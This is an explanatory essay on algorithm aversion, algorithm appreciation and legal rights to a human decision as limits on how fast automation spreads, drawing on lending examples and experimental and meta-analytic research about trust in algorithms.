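# Algorithm aversion and the right to a human decision as limits on the speed of automation

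## How can distrust or law slow a decision that a machine could make?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to that of an algorithm that is at least as accurate. A right to a human decision is a legal entitlement to have a person make a decision, or review it after a machine has made it. Both can keep people in a process after the technology to replace them works. In this literature, "algorithm" covers both formulas that add up a few numbers and modern machine-learning systems.

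Suppose someone applies online for a car loan. The lender's software gathers the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and a model uses them to calculate a score. The software then makes an offer or refuses the loan, depending on whether the score meets a threshold. This can take about a second, but the application may still wait for a person because of distrust or law.

Distrust can slow a lending decision when somebody rejects the model's score. A loan officer who thinks the model has misread the file can set the score aside and assess the application by hand. An applicant can refuse a machine's answer and ask for a person to decide, or go to a lender where people still make the decisions. Managers who expect such objections can keep human underwriters (the staff who judge credit risk) on files that the model could settle.

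The law can also slow a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives a loan refusal by a scoring model as a typical case. A decision about a person is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement requires a reviewer who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome and who actually weighs the case, so a clerk who clicks "confirm" on every score does not count.

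How much a legal right to human review slows decisions depends on when the review is required. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and each review takes ten minutes. If a person must review every decision before it takes effect, the lender needs about 167 hours of staff time a day. If the machine decides and a person reviews only the cases where applicants ask, the lender needs under four hours a day when 20 applicants ask.

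### The older finding behind the puzzle

Formulas generally judge risk at least as well as people do, so human accuracy does not easily explain the wait. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies (the count depends on how strictly one defines relevance) that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, mostly about success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. The statistical method did about as well or better in all but one, according to the conclusion reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In one of these studies, fourteen university counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, each after an interview of at least 45 minutes. Eleven did worse than an equation with two inputs, and the other three did not beat it by a significant margin.

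Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude formulas, which simply give every factor equal weight, tend to beat experts. In one example, 43 loan officers studied financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better. Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. An expert still has to choose the factors, but the formula then adds them up the same way every time.

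Mechanical methods usually match or beat human judges at prediction. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and human judges in 6% to 16%.

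Algorithmic underwriting also outperformed human underwriting in a recent randomised experiment on car loans, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed alike on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complicated ones. However, Khoei (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans deteriorated substantially relative to human underwriting during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the past had become a poor guide.

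Distrust of an algorithm counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is at least as accurate as the person. A loan officer who overrode a lending model in the spring of 2020, early in the pandemic, may have been more accurate than the model.

### Aversion, appreciation and how to measure them

Dawes had seen such resistance in practice. So far as he knew, one formula for telling neurosis from psychosis had outperformed every clinician who had tried the task, but a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it on the grounds that it made obvious errors. Much later, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion* and made it countable in experiments.

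In one experiment on algorithm aversion, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight pieces of information about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant would rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before ten rounds that paid a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten. The experimenters measured acceptance of the algorithm by the share who chose the model. Because they knew how accurate both sides were, they could also calculate how much money people would lose by refusing it. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38.

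A choice of this kind is all or nothing, and most advice in working life is not. A loan officer who sees a score may shift an estimate part of the way. Weight of advice captures that. It records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the measure in an experiment where 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving a weight of advice of 9/20, or 0.45.

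Participants who believed that the advice came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30. Those who believed that it came from an algorithm gave it more weight on average, although both groups saw the same number. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation.

Researchers measure the size of a gap like this with an effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here the difference is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so d is 0.42.

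One person can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion, since they might trust an algorithm over a stranger and still trust themselves over either. In the business-school experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgment, which people tend to favor whatever the alternative. Logg and colleagues point out that such a test cannot separate too little trust in algorithms from too much trust in oneself. Their own design removes that problem by comparing two outside advisers, but the advice is identical under both labels, so no participant turns down a better forecast for a worse one.

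People can show algorithm appreciation and still give algorithms too little weight. When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the accurate policy is usually to average it with one's own estimate, but people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward it. The advice in the photograph experiment, 163 pounds, was the average of 415 earlier guesses and almost exactly right. It deserved more than half the weight, but even participants who thought it came from an algorithm gave it less than half.

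Neither measure records time, so these experiments are weaker evidence about the speed of automation than they seem. An officer reads the file whether they move 30% or 45% of the way towards the model's figure, and the applicant waits about as long either way. More trust makes lending faster only when it leads the lender to stop sending files to the officer.

### Why the speed matters

Suppose a scoring model wrongly marks down people who have recently moved house. If it decides 1,000 applications a day and nobody notices the fault for a month, it will have decided about 30,000 applications. An officer reading the files might have spotted the pattern in the first week, but might also have missed it, because reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Slower decisions give people time to notice and correct harm, but this helps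 only if someone uses the time to check. The same is true of a slow rollout, in which a lender tries the model at a few branches first and can withdraw it before it affects most customers.

The delay also harms people, though its victims are harder to see. If the model is better, each month of human underwriting means more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Dawes argued on moral grounds that selecting or diagnosing people by a worse method because it feels more humane is "cheating the people we serve".

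A model's accuracy does not determine who gains from its speed. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in the working-paper version of the car-loan experiment, report that loans underwritten by machine had higher interest rates and fewer defaults. Fewer defaults benefit both borrowers and the lender, but the higher rates benefit the lender, so an applicant may have good reason to prefer dealing with a person.

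### Two expectations

Whether these limits last is in dispute, and two pieces of work from 2025 mark out the main positions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly even if its capabilities advance fast. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and the guide to it they published later the same year, rest on a distinction between deployment, when a company makes a new capability available, and diffusion, when people change how they work to use it. A company can deploy a capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight without it diffusing. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which fewer than 1% of users used on a given day almost a year after release.

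Narayanan and Kapoor see four stages between a capability and its effect on society, each with its own speed limit. Developers produce the capability, developers build it into a product, users learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In the lending case, an officer's distrust of the score belongs to the third stage and Article 22 to the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor think habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutional reform is much less certain. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

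The central step in their argument is that such limits lie outside the AI system. Improving a model doesn't change the law or retrain workers, so the limits remain even if the technology can improve itself. They add that many of the limits *should* lie outside the system, and describe their view as much as a prescription as a prediction. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong.

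Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, agree that much depends on human participation, but they expect competition to remove it. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind firms that hand over control, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. A lender that employs many underwriters has higher costs and gives slower answers than a rival that employs none. Its managers may still dislike the model, but that won't matter if customers leave for the rival.

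Kulveit and colleagues describe several other mechanisms that make automation harder to resist. Once a firm expects to automate a task, it has less reason to train people for it, so the number of competent underwriters falls even before automation replaces them all. AI work may also become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. The law offers less protection than it seems to, because companies that profit from automation can use those profits to influence legislation and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to protect human influence, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

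The two sides disagree about whether distrust and law will keep slowing automation as the models improve. They hardly differ on whether the models will improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant rapid progress for the sake of argument. For Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust and law are external to the technology and therefore still hold when it gets better. Kulveit and colleagues could agree that these limits are external, but reply that competition is too and that it gradually weakens both.

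Over a long period, the two accounts are harder to tell apart than they first appear. If a loan officer kept the job for another twenty years and then lost it to a cheaper rival's software, that would not clearly refute either account. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world their essay describes.

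## Do people trust algorithms less than they trust humans?

People do not generally trust algorithms less than they trust other people. In experiments where participants know nothing about an algorithm's record, they usually trust it at least as much as a human adviser. People are less willing to use an algorithm after they have seen it make mistakes, or when the alternative is their own judgment. Both situations are common at work. The two papers that named algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation put people in different situations, so their findings do not contradict each other.

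### Choosing after the model has made mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues thought that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off, but might stop using a satnav that had suggested the same detour.

To test this, they varied what people saw before choosing between a model and a human forecaster. They randomly divided the 361 participants in the admissions experiment into four groups. One group chose immediately. The other three first worked through 15 past applicants and learned how each had done. One of these groups made their own forecasts, one saw only the model's forecasts, and one did both. People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than those who had not.

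The model's lead in that task was modest, so the experimenters tried one where it was much larger. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011. They had five facts about each state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports. Those who saw any forecasts had ten practice rounds first. The single official forecast paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

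The larger of two runs had 1,036 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their official forecasts missed by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by 4.3. Betting on the model would have earned them 49 cents on average, against 30 cents for betting on themselves. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the raw data from this run, gives the choices in each group:

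| What participants saw before choosing | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 145 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 157 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 111 (44%) |
| Both | 255 | 106 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. This is a net shift of about one person in seven, or an effect size of roughly 0.29, between small and medium. Over 40% still chose the model after seeing its errors, and over 40% rejected it without having seen any. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that something besides visible error must also drive aversion.

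People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least willing to use the model, even though 610 of the 741 (83%) across all five experiments had watched it beat the human forecaster. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model win, the aversion remained clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

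People were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. In the airline task, seeing their own errors did not significantly change how likely participants were to bet on themselves, although those errors were about twice as large as the model's. Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.75 among people who had seen nothing and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model perform. Confidence in their own forecasts differed less, at 2.92 among people who had seen nothing and 2.78 among those who had seen only their own performance.

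Even after watching the model err, people on average rated it above themselves, but most still bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters also chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would use it.

Inflated expectations may explain part of the disappointment with the model. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank about 17 perfectly themselves. The model actually got 6 right and participants got 2, so the model fell further short of expectations. But inflated expectations cannot explain all of the disappointment. Among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with only 55% of those who had.

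### Why the order of events matters

In these experiments, people saw the algorithm perform before choosing whether to rely on it. There was little aversion among participants in the airline experiment who had not seen it perform, as a small majority of them chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore measured how people lose trust in an algorithm, rather than whether they trust it to begin with. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers often cite the work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

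The distinction matters for automation because errors come to light sooner in some workplaces than in others. A shop manager who uses a model to forecast weekly sales sees its errors every week. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether applicants the model rejected would have repaid. On this evidence, the shop manager has more chances to lose trust in a model, even if both models are equally good.

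None of the five experiments tested what happens when people adopt a model first and then see its errors while relying on it. Participants chose once, before the official forecasts, and then received no feedback and had no chance to switch. The experiments therefore do not cover cases where an employer installs a scoring system by default.

Two of the experiments changed other parts of the choice. In one, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but the experimenters varied the bonus rule. Participants were less willing to use the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth was enough to earn the bonus. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but left their confidence in the model about the same.

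The other experiment replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's. Each of 354 people chose between the model and one participant from the original admissions experiment, after seeing what that person had seen. Watching the model perform still made people less willing to choose it. Overall, they were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than the earlier participants had been to choose it over themselves, though this compares two separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. That would apply to loan officers but not to their customers.

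### Taking advice without a track record

Logg and colleagues studied how people respond to advice before they have any evidence of its accuracy. In their photograph experiment, where the task had a right answer, people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. They then tested matters of taste, where one might expect people to want a human.

In one of these experiments, 215 people forecast where ten songs would rank in that week's Billboard chart. They gave advice a weight of 0.37 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from other people. In another, 286 people predicted how someone would rate a possible date for looks, humour and company at dinner. The weights were 0.38 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.26 for advice labelled as other people's. As before, the advice was identical under both labels.

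Specialists predicted the opposite. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and offered a better chance at a $100 prize for more accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that human advice would get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it had got about 0.11 less.

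When 52 people could choose between an algorithm and another participant for advice on the photograph, most also favored the algorithm, with 39 choosing it.

In the experiment that most directly connects the two papers, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task. They told 403 people about the model but showed them no forecasts. Half chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and 88% of them chose the model's. The other half chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and 66% chose the model's. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people rated their own forecasts more highly than another participant's. Much of the apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be people's overconfidence in their own judgment.

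The 66% is also higher than the 54% in the airline run, where people faced nearly the same choice with the same lack of experience. A single percentage from one online sample is a poor guide to how many people would accept an algorithm, and differences between groups within an experiment are more informative.

### Professionals ignored everyone

Logg and colleagues then gave four tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 members of the online public. One task was the photograph. The others asked for the probability of an event:

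- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber-espionage by the end of that year
- the United Kingdom formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017

The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whether they thought it came from a person or an algorithm. They favoured neither, so this is not quite algorithm aversion.

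This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident and completely wrong one. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Professionals and lay people did about equally well when they thought the advice came from people, but lay people did better when both groups thought it came from an algorithm.

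The result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to the sanctions that were imposed on 29 December 2016. The statistical evidence that the algorithm's label widened the gap in accuracy is also fairly weak. Still, the finding is more directly relevant to automation than most in this literature, because professionals usually decide whether to use a score.

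### How one person can show both

Suppose a loan officer estimates what share of borrowers with a certain profile will default. Her first estimate is 10%. A colleague she doesn't know suggests 20%, and she moves to 12%, so her weight of advice is (12 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.2. For a similar profile, she again starts at 10%, but the suggestion of 20% comes from a model. She moves to 14%, a weight of 0.4. She gave the model's estimate twice the weight she gave her colleague's, so by this measure she shows algorithm appreciation.

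Her employer now asks whether her own estimates or the model's should determine her bonus for the next ten files. She gives the model's estimates a weight of 0.4 and her own 0.6, so she chooses her own. If the model is more accurate, her choice shows algorithm aversion. Yet she trusts the model as much as she did in the advice task, and only chooses differently because she can no longer combine the two estimates.

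Suppose she then reviews 15 old files, sees where the model went wrong, and lowers the weight she gives it to 0.3. She is now even less likely to bet on it. But she would still give it more weight than she gave the colleague, so an experimenter who measured only that comparison would record algorithm appreciation even after she had seen the model's errors.

Logg and colleagues observed something close to this in an experiment with 671 people. Some received advice from one randomly chosen person, and the others from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. The best weight was the usual one half for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm, but fell 0.66 short of the best weight for it, compared with 0.26 for the person.

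Real people don't strictly follow the loan officer's rule of choosing herself whenever she gives advice a weight below one half. If they did, it would be hard to explain why 66% preferred the airline model to themselves when the average weights in the advice experiments were below one half. Timing is one likely reason for the difference, because those who preferred the model chose before making an estimate, whereas people in the advice experiments had already committed to a number. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.45 can describe a group in which nearly half adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it.

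The effect of feedback may also depend on how researchers measure trust. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback shifts people away from algorithms and towards human forecasters when the forecasts are based on separate facts about a case, as in the admissions task. Studies of forecasts based on a series of past values, such as monthly sales, had found the opposite. But those studies measured how closely people followed advice, while the studies using separate facts asked people which forecaster they preferred. Harvey and De Baets therefore tested whether this difference in method, rather than the type of forecast, could explain the opposite results.

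*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found in two studies that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used the advice. If a lender's customers say in a survey that they would rather hear from a person, the lender has learned little about how they will respond to an algorithm's answer.

### How far the experiments reach

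Many studies of algorithm aversion ask people to imagine a decision. In one by Promberger and Baron, which Logg and colleagues mention, people imagined being patients and more often followed a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor than from a computer. In a 2024 preprint, which *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* cites, Logg and Schlund propose that the difference between hypothetical and real judgments explains why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation. This may well explain some of the conflict in the wider literature, but it cannot explain the conflict between the two founding papers, because participants in both earned rewards for accuracy.

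Even people asked to imagine being patients are not always averse to AI. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-analysed data that others had presented as evidence that people always prefer a human, and found that people did so only when both providers had the same record. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it.

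This seems to conflict with the airline experiment, where most people saw the model perform better and then rejected it. Participants in that experiment were choosing between the model and their own judgment, which may explain much of the difference. The form of the evidence may matter too, since 10 or 15 rounds of feedback show each mistake that a summary of past performance would hide.

The rewards in the founding experiments were real but small. Refusing the better forecaster cost the average participant in the airline experiment about 20 cents. A loan officer may lose their job for relying on a bad score but may never find out that ignoring a good one was a mistake. Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to use an algorithm, and these experiments can't show which.

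Laboratory studies also give advice to every participant, whereas people outside the laboratory can choose not to seek it. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* draws on a randomised trial of algorithmic advice for people choosing prescription drug insurance. The advice changed people's choices, but the consumers whom the researchers expected to respond most were less likely to seek it. Experiments that measure only how much weight people give to advice they have received miss this resistance.

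Most participants were students or online workers. The admissions experiments used people at a university laboratory, whose average age was between 21 and 24. The 70 national security staff are the only professionals in either founding paper. In the larger run of the airline experiment, 217 people failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, and another 187 left before making the choice.

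The wider literature has worse problems. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers and finding small samples, weak theory and analysis plans that were rarely registered in advance. Fewer than 10% of the papers had put their data in a public repository. Collins advises readers to change their minds only slightly in response to any single result until independent teams have repeated it.

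The founding papers hold up better than most. Logg and colleagues registered the analyses for most of their experiments in advance and posted their data. Dietvorst and colleagues also made their data public, and the re-analysis of their larger airline experiment matched the published figures. They disclose that some similar earlier studies of theirs gave weaker results, which is why they repeated the airline experiment with a much larger sample. The effect of seeing a model err is probably real, but it may not always be large.

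The algorithms were simple by current standards. Dietvorst and colleagues used statistical models built on a few facts, and Logg and colleagues mostly used averages of other people's guesses. Participants read a line or two about the algorithm and then saw numbers, but they could not question it or ask for its reasons. Human forecasters made 13% to 97% more error than the models, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not know whether aversion would persist if the model were many times more accurate. They thought the question was not very urgent because algorithms rarely outperformed people by more than this in practice, but AI systems have since made it more urgent.

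### Newer studies and language models

Recent work has not settled on one answer. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two studies with 1,199 people on how they judge mistakes. They again found significant algorithm aversion, meaning that people condemned an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. They also tested whether the bias depends on which method people regard as conventional.

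Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion in a preregistered online experiment. Participants read five answers to economic questions and marked each as correct or incorrect. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from human economists and others that they came from AI chatbots. The label did not systematically change their verdicts.

Antoniou had set out to separate two possible causes of aversion, using a simple model of the evaluator's decision. The evaluator approves an answer if

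E[q | s, g] ≥ c

Here q is the true quality of the answer, s is what the evaluator can tell about that quality from reading, g is the answer's source, and c is the evaluator's dislike of that source. The left-hand side is the quality the evaluator expects given s and g. Someone can therefore reject a chatbot's answer because they expect chatbots to be worse, or because they dislike relying on one even when the answer is good. If aversion faded as quality became easier to judge, beliefs about ability would be the likely cause. The data showed no aversion, so there was no cause to identify.

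The two results are compatible because Tariq and colleagues asked people to judge errors, while Antoniou's participants had no record of the chatbot's errors. The founding papers show the same division with older systems.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied how 400 employees in South Korea responded to investment advice from language models. The participants were aged 35 to 55 and bore the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then revise the allocation. Their bonus depended on how the portfolio performed. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o, but none of them learned which model had produced it.

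About 81% changed their allocation. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the suggested adjustment. Choi and colleagues measured the overall influence of the advice by placing every portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The gap between the two groups was 0.37. It would have been 1 if everybody had copied the advice and 0 if everybody had ignored it. This measure differs from weight of advice, but the result is close to the weights of 0.34 to 0.50 that lay people gave to much simpler algorithms in the experiments by Logg and colleagues.

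Following the aggressive advice brought savers higher expected returns but also higher risk, and the choice of recommendation made no detectable difference to return per unit of risk. Since no choice was clearly better, the savers' caution in going only halfway was reasonable and does not count as algorithm aversion.

Choi and colleagues' result also cannot count as algorithm appreciation, because no participant received advice from a human. They collected the data in the spring of 2024, when both models were among the most advanced available, and newer models have since replaced them. Each saver saw only one recommendation and did not see whether it succeeded or failed.

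One result does fit the older finding about self-confidence. Savers who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better than the recommended one revised their allocations as much as everyone else, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation.

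## What makes people accept or refuse an algorithm's judgment?

People mostly accept an algorithm's judgment when they think it does the task better than a person would and don't feel the task needs personal treatment. If either condition fails, they usually prefer a human. This explanation has the broadest support because it comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The evidence for more specific causes is narrower and often comes from a single paper.

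### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each effect size compared people's responses to AI and to humans in the same role. Coders rated each of the 93 kinds of decision in the studies on whether AI seems more capable than humans and whether personal treatment seems necessary.

Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people favoured AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). If one person rates an AI and another rates a human doing the same job, a d of −0.50 means the human gets the higher rating about 64% of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. A d of 0.27 means the AI gets it about 58% of the time.

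MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and for running an experiment with human participants. Patients want personal treatment and resist AI diagnosis even though AI does at least as well as people, which counts as algorithm aversion. Resistance to AI running an experiment does not, because the task needs little personal treatment but AI had not yet proved itself at it.

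Qin and colleagues also analysed the four combinations separately. After they removed eight extreme results, the average effects were as follows, with positive numbers favouring AI:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Results vary a lot around these averages. Even in the one combination that favours AI, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of similar studies to find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some will find a mild preference for humans. The overall pattern held when they dropped the lower-quality studies. They found signs of publication bias (striking results get published more often) in one of the three combinations that favour humans, using the test to which they gave most weight.

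They also sorted the decisions by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involves, as rated by thirteen coders. No combination that used either rating significantly predicted when people would favour AI. People slightly favoured humans even for analytical tasks that seemed to need no personal treatment (d = −0.20).

The coding is the weakest part of the analysis, because the capability ratings came from coders and not from the original participants. The results therefore show that people tend to favour AI for tasks where outsiders rate it as capable, but not that a person's own belief in its capability makes them favour it. The coders may also have shared the participants' attitudes and rated AI lower on tasks where they would have disliked it themselves.

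A single rating per task also hides differences between the people involved. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal work that AI does better, while an applicant sees it as very personal. Similarly, lending managers probably see a loan application as a calculation, while applicants see it as a judgment on their lives. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower trust and fairness ratings.

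The studies that Qin and colleagues pooled date from 2000 to 2022, so they mostly predate the public's experience with chatbots. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that other factors matter besides capability and personal treatment.

Several other factors changed the size of the effects. The preference for AI was stronger:

- for physical robots than for software
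- when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour
- when each participant judged only the AI or only the human, rather than both
- in countries with low unemployment

The preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. But countries differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that going online makes a person distrust AI.

The robot result may not hold everywhere. In *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, a meta-analysis, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that aversion was stronger when the AI had a body or was highly human-like, but weaker or even reversed in very embarrassing situations, where customers may be glad a machine won't judge them. An applicant with an old bankruptcy might prefer lending software for the same reason.

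### Tasks that seem to need intuition

People may refuse an algorithm's judgment because they think the task depends on feeling or intuition, which they believe machines lack. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes six experiments on this with over 56,000 participants. In one, four Facebook advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

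These were real consumers who did not know they were in an experiment. But Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed. People can also click on an advertisement without committing to anything.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that people's beliefs about a task and about algorithms change how much they rely on one, because the task stayed the same. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36.

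The dating result differs from the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found in their matchmaking experiment, perhaps because the advice was different. Their participants were predicting a stranger's taste, and the human advice came from other participants. People who click on a dating advertisement presumably want advice for themselves, from someone who claims to be good at giving it.

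### Patients who feel unique

Health care shows a similar difference between advice for oneself and advice for others. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They also cared less about differences in performance between providers when the provider was automated.

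Longoni and colleagues trace this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will miss what is particular about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more, but that is only a correlation. A stronger test is to remove the worry. When Longoni and colleagues did this in one experiment by asking about care for somebody else, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, and when the AI only supported a human provider who made the decision.

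Keeping a human provider in charge limits how much labour AI can save. According to NYU Stern's account of the research, Bonezzi recommends that physicians check and endorse the AI's recommendations. If they check properly, each patient still takes some of a physician's time.

The resistance has limits. In these same data, Pezzo and Beckstead found a preference for an AI known to be better. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had claimed resistance only when all else is equal. Patients count automation as a drawback, but a large enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh it.

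Suppose a patient values having a human doctor as much as five percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. She will refuse an AI that is two points more accurate than the doctor and accept one that is eight points more accurate. But if she gives an AI only half credit for its greater accuracy, the eight points count as four, and she will refuse that one too. She will then accept an AI only if it is more than ten points more accurate than the doctor.

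### Acting on advice and rating it

People seem less willing to accept AI advice when they must act on it than when they only rate it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while those who evaluated content as bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rate a health plan written by AI as highly as one written by a human, but are more likely to adopt the human's plan.

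Acting may not be the only cause, because the two groups of studies also used different tasks. But the comparison fits Qin and colleagues' finding that AI does better on measures of attitudes than on measures of behaviour. A lender that shows sample decisions to a survey panel may therefore find little resistance there, but more from applicants who need the money.

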